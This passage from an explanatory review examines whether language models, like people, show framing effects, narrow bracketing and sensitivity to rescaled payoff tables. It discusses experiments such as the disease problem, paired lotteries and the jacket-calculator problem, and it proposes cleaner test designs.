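| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be |
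| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die |

Of the participants who read the gain wording, 72% chose the sure programme. Of those who read the loss wording, only 22% did.

Prospect theory explains the switch by a change of reference point. The word "saved" invites readers to start from a world in which all 600 people die, so 200 survivors count as a gain. The word "die" invites them to start from a world in which nobody dies, so 400 deaths count as a loss. The theory then values each outcome on a curve that flattens in both directions, so that the first 200 lives matter more than the last 200. A simple curve of this kind gives a gain of x the value √x and a loss of x the value −√x:

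- Under gain wording, the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2.
- Under loss wording, the sure programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth 2/3 × (−√600) ≈ −16.3.

This chooser takes the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which the calculation leaves out, and counts losses more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). Loss aversion does not change which option the chooser prefers here, because it multiplies −20 and −16.3 by the same number. Ge and colleagues point out that choices between pure losses therefore cannot be used to separate loss aversion from how decisively someone chooses.

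### Are the two versions really equivalent?

The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme saves 200 or more people in the gain version and 200 or fewer in the loss version, so it is sensible to choose it only in the gain version. Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure programme in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

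The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group the drop was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even when the text said "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years, 63% of students chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

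The "at least" reading is also implausible for money. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) make this point about the 1,000/2,000 example in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. People switch choices in that example just as they do in the disease problem.

A related objection is that the description of the sure programme gives only half of its outcome, while the description of the gamble gives all of it. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger wrote out both halves, stating that the sure programme would save 200 people and fail to save the other 400, people's choices no longer depended on the frame. This may be because the full wording removed the ambiguity, but it also removed the frame by combining gain and loss wording.

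Another objection is that a speaker's choice of words can itself convey relevant information. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie (2008) call two descriptions logically equivalent if each implies the other, and information equivalent if a listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that a rational listener must respond identically only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

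In one experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention whichever colour came up more often than they expected. A listener who knows this can use the colour mentioned to infer something about what the speaker expected.

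Sher and McKenzie also looked for such signals in the disease problem. Participants read a full description of both programmes, said which one they preferred, and then described the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording works as a recommendation. If half of all speakers prefer the sure programme, a committee member who hears "saved" should estimate a 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63% chance that the speaker prefers the sure programme. After hearing "die", the estimate should be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52) ≈ 27%.

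This does not yet explain the original result. The participants usually used both "saved" and "die" to describe the gamble, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used one frame for both programmes. It is unclear why saying "saved" about both programmes would recommend the sure one. Sher and McKenzie called their evidence sparse, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had established that wording carries this signal in risky choices. The evidence is much stronger for descriptions of a single option, such as a treatment with an 85% survival rate or a 15% death rate.

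Both objections matter for language models, which learn from human writing and may have picked up the same habits of interpretation. An experiment avoids the "at least" reading if it states each outcome in full or uses money. It avoids hidden recommendations if the wording doesn't appear to come from someone with a view on the choice. The 1,000/2,000 example largely avoids both problems. Experiments that use the disease problem or ask the model for advice are more open to these objections.

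### Six models choose with and without extra information

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on their four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They used the mirrored versions, so each topic appeared in both gain and loss wording. Each scenario came with seven cards that gave further details about the options, and a model could read at most 0, 2, 3 or 4 of them before choosing. The table shows how often the models took the safe option when they could read no cards, and how the gap between gain and loss wording changed with the card limit.

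| Model | Safe, gain wording (no cards) | Safe, loss wording (no cards) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

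With no cards, all six models took the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Each gap compares 120 runs under gain wording with 120 under loss wording (119 in one case). The models answered without extended reasoning, and none is among the leading models of late 2026.

For three of the four topics, the gain and loss versions describe the same outcomes. If a storm threatens 600 units of equipment, for example, saving 200 for certain means losing 400 for certain. The outbreak is less clear, because Chandramouli and Gernand describe it only as "expected to affect 600 people", whereas Tversky and Kahneman's disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. The loss version states that 400 people die, but a reader of the gain version learns only that 200 are saved and has to assume that the other 400 die.

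This flaw cannot fully explain the gaps in five of the six models. A quarter of the runs under each wording use the outbreak, so it can add at most 25 points to a model's gap, and those five models had gaps of 41 points or more.

The "at least" reading is more of a concern in this experiment, because the word "exactly" appears in only two of the eight paraphrases and in none of the versions behind the table. The cards provide a partial check. One states what the safe option keeps and another states what it loses, so a model that opens both has the full outcome. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened the card on benefits in 86% of its runs and the card on the worst case in 95%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points, so ambiguity in the safe option is unlikely to explain the gap, at least for this model.

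Chandramouli and Gernand told each model that it was taking part in a decision-making study, which may also have enlarged the gaps. Bose found that naming the framing experiment in a prompt greatly widened the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand did not name any experiment, but they mentioned the study in every condition, so the effect of mentioning it is unknown.

Some models' results depended much more on exact wording than others'. Across the original scenarios and their two paraphrases, the gap without cards varied by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 points for the least steady.

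### Why the smaller gap with cards is hard to interpret

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. Wording may affect models less when they have more information, but the design allows several other explanations.

Offering cards changed the format of the task as well as the information available. With no cards, a model read the scenario and answered at once. With cards, it first named the cards it wanted, then read them and answered in a second turn. The comparison between two and four cards avoids this problem. In that comparison, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 points in GPT-4o-mini.

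The information on the cards also favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble took effect two weeks later than the safe programme and had unknown side effects. Only the card on benefits gave the gamble an advantage. Models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which both emphasised how the gamble could fail.

Making a model more likely to choose the safe option under both wordings can shrink the gap between them, even if the wording affects the log-odds as much as before. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the safe option are 2 under gain wording and 0 under loss wording. It then chooses the safe option 88% and 50% of the time, a gap of 38 points. If the cards add 3 to the log-odds under both wordings, the figures become 99% and 95%, a gap of 4 points. The wording still shifts the log-odds by 2, but that shift changes the percentages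 much less when both are close to 100%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this description. Its gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, yet in Chandramouli and Gernand's regression the effect of loss wording on its log-odds was −2.1 in both conditions. The four-card estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to −0.7. A general increase in safe choices cannot explain Qwen3's results, because its estimated effect shrank from −5.2 with no cards to −0.4 with two, then grew to −3.3 with four.

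Finally, the cards mixed gain and loss wording, as Kühberger's complete descriptions did. A smaller gap could therefore come from reading the outcomes in both forms rather than from learning something new about the options. To separate these explanations, a study would need cards that favour neither option and a condition in which the cards only restate the outcomes.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs on that scenario, and in at least 96% on every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps were 3 points or less. The models may have recognised the textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. They may also have treated the two outbreak versions as different situations, which the text permits.

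### The comparison with 198 students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards in each. When students opened no cards or one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. This 19-point difference is smaller than any model's difference without cards. When students opened two or more cards, the wording made no clear difference.

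The students never saw the mirrored versions, so we can't separate the effect of wording from that of topic. The two gain scenarios also always came first, so fatigue could produce a gap even if framing had no effect.

The students also decided for themselves how many cards to open. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions, so the groups differ in effort as well as in information. The evidence that the gap depended on the number of cards was weak, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.06 from two standard methods. Chandramouli and Gernand call the comparison exploratory and do not claim that reading cards reduced framing effects in people.

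### Advice that changes with the wording

People who consult a model about a risky decision usually describe something they are considering and ask what to do, rather than presenting a sure option and a gamble. Yuyao Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios of this kind for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, with 60 each on healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version describes a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version describes a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one.

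The researchers used four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at a temperature of zero. They also asked for scores from 1 to 5, including one for how risky the action was. In 6,644 cases, a model gave valid answers to the gain, loss and neutral versions of a scenario at the same probability. The model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of these cases (32.4%).

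Only 42 of these changes were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The other 98.1% involved "uncertain", so an evaluation that counted only reversals would have missed them. In 1,301 groups the model answered "uncertain" under gain wording and "no" under loss wording, and in 681 it answered "yes" under gain wording and "uncertain" under loss wording. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, and in both the advice is less favourable when the user mentions failure.

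Loss wording raised the models' risk score only slightly, by 0.285 points on average. With only three possible answers, a small shift in the score can switch a model's answer between "uncertain" and "no", so the 32.4% depends on how often models were close to switching as well as on how strongly the wording affected them. The shift was largest, at 0.535 points, when success was least likely, and fell to 0.109 when the chance of success was 80%.

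Qwen3-VL-235B changed its recommendation least often, in 21.6% of groups, and GPT-4o-mini most often, in 63.3%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, changed theirs in about a third of groups. Ge and colleagues found that wording lotteries as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models, but those lotteries had a best option that could be calculated, and these requests for advice do not.

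#### Ruling out noise and odd phrasing

Some of these changes could be random, because models served over the internet do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. To measure this variation, Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 of the scenarios. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. Random variation therefore explains at most about a fifth of the changes.

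The effect might also have come from the templates' stiff sentences. The researchers rewrote each of the 32 scenarios by hand in a conversational style, keeping every fact and number. Recommendations changed in 36.8% of comparisons that used the original templates and 34.2% of those that used the rewrites, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### A redescription, but not a neutral one

The loss version describes the same choice in different words, and its sentence covers every possibility, so the "at least" reading is unlikely. But it has no sure option, so the experiment does not test prospect theory's claim that people prefer a gamble to a sure loss. The experiment is more like describing a treatment by its survival rate in one version and its death rate in the other.

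Sher and McKenzie's objection applies most strongly to that kind of description. The prompts are in the first person ("I am considering ..."), so the wording appears to come from the user. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it or may think it unusually high, so an adviser who becomes more cautious is responding to real information. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by telling the models that software had picked the wording at random. Their results show that advice depends on how users phrase a probability, but not that all of this dependence is irrational.

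#### Restating probabilities in a standard form

The researchers then tried two remedies. One, an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms, reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. The other, which they call probability canonicalization, rewrites the gain and loss versions of the prompt as the same sentence, giving a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. This reduced the rate to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% rate when the same prompt was repeated.

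The method guarantees that match because, once both versions have become the same sentence, the model receives the same prompt twice and its answers can differ only through random variation. The result is weak evidence of the model's own ability to recognize the same choice in different wording, which the instruction tested more directly and with much less success.

Rewriting questions in a standard form could still be useful in practice, much like the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman described for people. In the experiment, the researchers knew which sentence held the probability and what its complement was. A working system would have to find these in whatever the user typed, and an error would change the facts of the question. The standard sentence also always puts success first, and a different standard might lead to different advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that advice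 can be consistent and still be bad.

### When the loss version describes a different situation

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reports that prospect theory predicts many of the choices of five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning. Payne wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have memorised them. Each scenario offers a choice between a sure improvement of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with an expected value of 0.5. The table shows how often the models chose the sure option, with results pooled across all five.

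| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

The models took more risk in the championship, maritime and border scenarios when outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains. They took much less risk in the career scenario, and the wording made little difference in the merger and trade route scenarios. The championship game, a civilian scenario, produced the largest effect by a wide margin, although Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The military effects were more uniform in direction.

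None of these pairs tests description invariance, because the gain and loss versions describe different situations. In the championship scenario, the gain version has the score level with two minutes left, while the loss version has the coach's team 15 points behind. A coach who cares only about winning should take the sure lead when the score is level, because the alternatives offer only a 50% or 25% chance of going ahead. At 15 points behind, preventing the opponent from scoring another half point is useless, so the coach may as well try something drastic. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for attacking. The models' choices reverse because the situations differ, and one consistent goal can explain both answers.

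The military scenarios have the same problem. In the loss version of the border dispute, a rival state has occupied regions that "rightfully belong" to the model's own state. In the gain version, the rival's conduct is an opportunity to expand. Answers matched the rival's forces 74.8% of the time in the loss version and 32.5% of the time in the gain version. A leader might well accept more risk to recover territory than to acquire it.

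Payne's options bring the same improvement in both versions, but the loss version starts from a worse position. It is therefore not a reflection either, since a reflection would turn a gain of 0.5 points into a loss of 0.5 points. Unlike in the 1,000/2,000 example, nothing offsets the different starting position, so the results show how models respond to being behind or under threat. They are relevant to anyone who might consult a model in a crisis, but they are not evidence of inconsistency.

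A version that describes outcomes as losses can also change the task by adding an instruction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of how models behave in auctions and other markets, gave models an initial sum, described outcomes as losses from it, and told them to think carefully about what they might lose. The results were noisy, and most of the study's changes of this kind made the models play slightly worse. Even a clear result would not have shown whether the wording or the instruction caused it.

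#### The purely mathematical version

Payne also tested GPT-4o and o3 without the stories, giving them the three options as probability distributions over a change Δ, with a starting position either at or below a reference point. When the models could call the options equally good, o3 did so every time and GPT-4o did so in 98% of its answers. When they had to pick one, both chose the sure option in all 399 valid answers, whatever the starting position. Payne infers that framing effects come from the language of the scenarios and disappear without it.

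The prompt also gave a formula for the value of each change, V(Δ) = Δ. This makes the chooser neutral towards risk and the starting position irrelevant, so the question has a correct answer, which is that all three options are equally good. Any model that can do the arithmetic will give that answer under both versions, even if its choices without the formula would depend on whether it was ahead or behind.

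The arithmetic did not have the same effect in the stories. Payne estimates that o3 calculated the expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios. It still took more risk in the loss versions of the maritime and border scenarios. Because the expected values were equal, the calculation could not settle the choice, and o3 turned to other considerations, such as deterrence and the danger of escalation, which differ between the two versions of the story. A researcher could test whether the story itself matters by stating the starting position and the amounts in plain sentences, leaving out the formula, and making the final outcomes match.

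## Do models notice that separate choices add up to one outcome?

People and firms often make several choices whose results add up to one total. Broad bracketing, the opposite of narrow bracketing, means picking the combination with the best total. When a text describes only the separate choices, the reader has to add up their results.

### Two reasonable choices that make a bad pair

The standard test is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker reran it in 2009 with smaller amounts. The participant makes both choices, and both count:

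- Choice one is between A, a sure gain of 2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining 10.
- Choice two is between C, a sure loss of 7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing 10.

Most people in the 1981 study chose A and D. The table shows what each combination pays in total if the two draws are independent.

| Combination | Total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −5.10 for sure | −5.10 |
| A and D | 25%: +2.40; 75%: −7.60 | −5.10 |
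| B and C | 25%: +2.50; 75%: −7.50 | −5.00 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +10; 37.5%: 0; 56.25%: −10 | −5.00 |

A gains 2.40 for certain, and D loses 10 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise. Together they give a 25% chance of gaining 2.40 and a 75% chance of losing 7.60. C loses 7.50 for certain, and B gains 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Together they give a 25% chance of gaining 2.50 and a 75% chance of losing 7.50. B and C together have the same odds as A and D, but each outcome is better by 0.10.

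Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore rank B and C above A and D, whatever their attitude to risk, so choosing A and D even once is an error. A very cautious person might take A and C to limit the loss to 5.10, and a bold one might take B and D for the small chance of ending 10 ahead. The 1,000/2,000 example is a weaker test, because someone who cares only about expected value can switch answers there without being inconsistent.

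Narrow bracketing explains how people arrive at the dominated pair. The simple curve from the disease problem values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −√x. Applied to each choice separately, it gives these values:

- In choice one, A is worth √2.40 ≈ 1.55 and B is worth ¼ × √10 ≈ 0.79.
- In choice two, C is worth −√7.50 ≈ −2.74 and D is worth ¾ × (−√10) ≈ −2.37.

This chooser takes A and D. Applied to the totals, the same curve values A and D together at about −1.68 and B and C together at about −1.66, so the chooser would now prefer B and C. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) studies the general case of a person who sorts sources of income into groups, judges the risk within each group and then combines the results. It shows that larger groups make it easier to avoid dominated combinations.

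A different mistake is to combine the risks but ignore how they are related. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, calls this correlation neglect and separates it from narrow bracketing. Correlation neglect cannot explain a choice of A and D over B and C, because each of those pairs contains only one gamble. The relation between the draws affects the total only when B and D, the two gambles, are chosen together.

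### How people bracket

The amounts in the 1981 study were a hundred times larger, and participants did not play for real money. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in a draft of *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, report that 73% of participants took A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman did the adding for participants, offering the totals of A and D and of B and C as two lotteries, every participant chose the dominant one.

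In Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment with real money, 28% of participants chose A and D, and 11% chose B and C. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce each combination 25% of the time, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the 28% alone. A statistical model that Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted to answers from an unpaid survey classed 89% of respondents as narrow bracketers and 11% as broad.

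These experiments can show that someone failed to bracket broadly, but not that they bracketed narrowly. They also reveal little about how people who avoided A and D bracketed their choices. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments to address both problems. Participants divided money between risky investments, shared money between other people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Each decision had one or more parts, and the payoff depended only on the sum across those parts.

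The same part appeared in several decisions alongside different other parts. Someone who brackets narrowly should answer it the same way each time. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021), an economics paper, similarly defines narrow bracketing as making the same choice from one menu whatever the other menu contains. Someone who brackets broadly should instead end up with the total they most prefer among those available.

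In the published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024) found that 40% to 43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. Many participants failed both tests, because a few careless answers can be enough to fail a strict test. Ellis and Freeman also asked which rule described each person best, giving less credit to rules that permit a wider range of behaviour. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, and broad bracketing best described 13%.

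Only 6% fitted an intermediate rule best. Under that rule, a person maximises

α × u(this part) + (1 − α) × u(the total),

where u is utility and α measures how narrowly the person brackets. If people combined their choices but gave the total too little weight, this rule should have done well. Its poor showing suggests to Ellis and Freeman that narrow bracketing is a shortcut. People may not know how to combine the parts, may not realise that it pays, or may want to save effort. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

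A literature search in early December 2026 found no study that gives a language model the paired choices. The closest evidence comes from a shopping problem, a test about lost money, and lists that contain the same option several times.

### The same saving on a cheap or a dear purchase

Bini and colleagues gave models another problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A shopper is about to buy a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and learns that another branch, five minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $10. In the second version, the jacket costs $15 and the calculator costs $125, or $120 at the other branch. Bini and colleagues shortened the trip from the original 20 minutes because inflation had reduced the value of $5.

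In both versions, the same drive saves $5 and lowers the total bill from $140 to $135. People tend to make the trip for the cheap calculator but not for the expensive one, as if the saving mattered only in proportion to the item's price. This is an example of mental accounting, which means treating money differently depending on its category.

| Model | Same pattern as people | Rational | Other |
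|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the four models usually or always showed the human pattern. Claude 3 Opus's results are harder to interpret because Bini and colleagues do not define "other" for this item. In the 1,000/2,000 example, they counted some consistent answers as "other". If they did the same here, Claude may have given the same answer to both versions.

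The two versions are equivalent only if the shopper will buy both items either way and the prices carry no other information. A branch that charges a third less for a calculator may have other bargains, and a 4% reduction is weaker evidence of that. The shopper also goes home with different goods in each version, although the drive itself only saves them $5.

The prompt showed both versions together and told the model to treat them as completely separate, so a model could see that the saving and the drive were the same. It could also take two nearly identical questions as a hint that the answers should differ, or recall the published result. Asking about each version in a separate conversation, with unfamiliar products, would give clearer evidence.

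More importantly, the problem contains only one decision, whether to drive. It tests whether a model judges a saving against the price of one item or against the whole bill. A model could answer this problem as people typically do and still add up two lotteries correctly.

### A lost ticket and a lost investment

In another problem from the same 1981 paper, a theatregoer arrives to find they have lost either their ticket or cash worth the price of a ticket, and must decide whether to buy a ticket now. In both versions they have lost the same amount and can see the play for the same further sum. Someone who treats the lost ticket as part of the cost of the play, but the lost cash as unrelated, may buy only after losing cash.

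Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, adapted this into one of 30 tests they ran on 20 models. The model plays a manager who has decided to make an investment. In one version, the manager loses the investment for good, and the model decides whether it would make another like it. In the other, the manager suffers a separate loss of the same size, and the model decides whether the original decision still stands.

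The researchers generated five cases for each of 200 management scenarios and asked about the two versions in separate calls. They let the models reason before answering on a seven-point scale and reversed the scale in a random half of the tests. Their score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. Answers of 7 and 2, for example, score 5/7 ≈ 0.71, and a model that answers at random scores about zero on average. GPT-4o scored 0.74 for mental accounting, one of its highest scores in the set.

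Replacing the ticket with an investment weakens the test because a lost investment, unlike a lost ticket, may be strong evidence about the value of what the manager would buy next. A sensible manager could refuse to repeat a venture that has just failed and still go ahead after an unrelated loss. One question is also about making a new investment, while the other is about keeping to a plan. The score of 0.74 shows that GPT-4o treated the situations very differently, but not that it treated equal losses inconsistently.

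Even in the original problem, the two versions are equivalent only for someone who ignores how the money was lost. Frisch's tennis problem, described earlier, raised a similar difficulty, because most students defended letting a past payment influence them. A closer test for models would keep the ticket, state that the cause of the loss gives no information about the play, and ask the same question in both versions.

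### One option listed several times

The reverse problem arises when a menu lists one option several times, as if each copy were a separate option. Exact copies do not change the available outcomes, so a consistent model should choose the repeated option no more often in total than when it was listed once.

The usual way of turning scores into probabilities does not guarantee this. Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the menu gains five exact copies of B and all the scores stay the same, the probability of A becomes

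0.70 / (0.70 + 6 × 0.30) = 28%.

The six entries for B now total 72%, but the odds of A against any one of them have not changed. In the portfolio tests described earlier, a model earned a perfect score if adding a dominated third option did not change the odds between the first two. When the added options are copies, the same property produces the inconsistency.

Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, tested small models that choose from a list in a single step, for example to send a customer's question to the right department. In one case, a customer asks about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. The model Laya-421M gave the correct option, an enquiry about card terms, a probability of 91%. After the researchers added five reworded copies of a wrong option about finding cash machines, that probability fell to 17%. Across 100 questions, adding five reworded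 copies of a wrong option cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 56%.

Accuracy depends on which single entry has the highest score, so the dilution in the formula cannot explain the lost accuracy. In the example with A and B, A is still the most likely entry, at 28% against 12% for each of B's entries. Ahmmed and Tuhin trace much of the loss to Laya's design, in which the text of each option influences the scores of the others. Near-copies raised one another's scores and overtook the right answer in 32 of the 100 questions.

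Rewording also affects accuracy. Another model, Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, scores every option independently, so an exact copy would score the same as the original and could not change the ranking. Its accuracy was still only 63% with three reworded copies of the wrong option and 57% with five. Some of the new wordings must have scored higher than the right answer when the original wording had not, and each added wording gives the wrong option another chance to do so.

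The researchers correct for this by lowering an option's score by the logarithm of the number of near-copies on the list. In the example with A and B, this gives the six entries for B the combined weight of one option and returns A to 70%. This correction raised Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD's accuracy with five copies from 57% to 74% without further training.

Every question in this test has a right answer, so it measures classification and gives little direct evidence about preferences. The reworded copies are also only roughly equivalent to the originals. One, for example, adds the address of a branch office. A test of economic choice would repeat a lottery or portfolio exactly, state that the entries are identical, and count how often the model picks any of them. Large conversational models might recognise exact copies easily, but Ahmmed and Tuhin did not test such models.

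### A test in three versions

The paired choices would show more directly whether a model combines its decisions. A suitable experiment would have three versions, each in new conversations.

| Version | What the model reads | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | One of the two choices, with no mention of the other | A or B; or C or D |
| Together | Both choices, with a statement that the payoffs add up and the draws are independent | One of the four combinations |
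| Summed | The total amounts and probabilities for each combination | One of the four combinations |

The separate version is a baseline. Taking A in one conversation and D in another is not a mistake, because the model cannot know that the results will be added. The other two versions are strictly equivalent to each other. They should use the same answer format and vary the order of the combinations. The summed version should list all four totals. Tversky and Kahneman listed only two, which also left out the cautious and the bold combinations.

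Suppose a model chooses A in 90% of separate conversations and D in 80%. If it ignores the connection when it sees both choices, it should choose A and D together about 72% of the time (0.90 × 0.80). If it does so at about that rate in the together version but almost never in the summed version, it can recognise the better total but does not work it out from the separate choices. If it often chooses A and D even in the summed version, there is another cause, perhaps position bias or difficulty comparing the numbers.

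A high rate in the together version alone has two possible explanations. The model may not try to add the payoffs, or it may add them wrongly. Two further checks can separate these:

- In another conversation, the model calculates the four totals without choosing. If it gets them right but still takes A and D in the together version, it can do the arithmetic and has failed to combine. If it gets them wrong, the arithmetic may be to blame.
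- The tester changes choice two and leaves choice one as it is. A model that brackets narrowly keeps giving the same answer to choice one. A model that combines the choices but makes slips should respond to the change, and should make fewer mistakes when the amounts are round numbers.

A model can also avoid choosing A and D together without considering the two choices jointly. B has a higher expected value than A (2.50 versus 2.40), while C and D tie at −7.50. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts, so someone who maximises expected value does equally well by deciding separately. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* identifies the preferences for which narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices. Ge and colleagues found that the leading reasoning models chose between lotteries much as an expected-value maximiser would. Such a model would pass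 the test whether or not it noticed that the choices add up to one outcome.

Testing these models requires a goal that depends on the total in a different way, such as a prize awarded only if the total reaches 10. The first choice could be between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the second between a sure 6 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. A model that maximises expected value in each choice separately would take the gamble in the first (5 against 4) and the sure amount in the second (6 against 5). It would then reach 10 only half the time, whereas taking both sure amounts reaches 10 every time. The right answer no longer depends on the model's attitude to risk, much as in Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment.

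### Prices in parts

A price can also appear as a total or as a base amount plus fees. The literature search found no study that compares models' choices under the two descriptions, but people do respond to the difference. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops support AI shopping agents, cites field experiments in which people bought more, and chose higher-quality items, when fees were revealed late. It also cites research showing that buyers who make a choice based on a low initial price tend to stay with it after they see the full price.

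The three-version design would also work here. Suppose one hotel room costs 90 plus a compulsory cleaning fee of 25, and an identical room costs 110 with no extras. The totals are 115 and 110, so the second room is better for anyone who prefers to pay less. A model that picks the second room when it reads the totals but the first when it reads the parts has either added wrongly or not added at all. Asking it to calculate both totals would again help to show which.

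The two descriptions are strictly equivalent only if the text states every charge at the start. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show a total price, but they may leave government charges out of that total until just before the customer agrees to pay. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that a page can follow the rule by saying that tax is added at checkout, which leaves an agent with a fixed budget unable to tell whether it can afford the purchase. An agent that hesitates over such a page is responding to missing information, not to a different description of the same price.

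## Do models choose the same way when a payoff table is rescaled or retold?

In a game, each player's outcome depends on the other players' actions as well as their own. Economists summarise a two-player game in a payoff table, which lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, the numbers are penalties, so lower is better. Each cell gives your penalty first and the other player's second.

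| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| You choose B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If you only want to keep your own penalty low, A is the better choice whatever the other player does. It gives you 6 instead of 10 if they choose A, and 0 instead of 2 if they choose B. The same is true for the other player, so you both receive 6, although you would each have received 2 if you had both chosen B. Choosing A counts as defecting and choosing B as cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of actions from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

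A researcher can present this game with larger or smaller numbers, or replace the table with a story about rival firms or allied governments. Both approaches have changed models' choices substantially, but only some of these changes leave the game the same.

### When two tables describe the same game

Suppose the numbers capture everything the players care about, so that your utility is simply minus your penalty. Your four possible utilities are then 0, −2, −6 and −10. Halve each of them and add 5, and they become 5, 4, 2 and 0. This is a positive affine transformation, and it leaves your best responses unchanged:

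- If the other player chooses A, you previously compared −6 for A with −10 for B. You now compare 2 with 0.
- If the other player chooses B, you previously compared 0 for A with −2 for B. You now compare 5 with 4.

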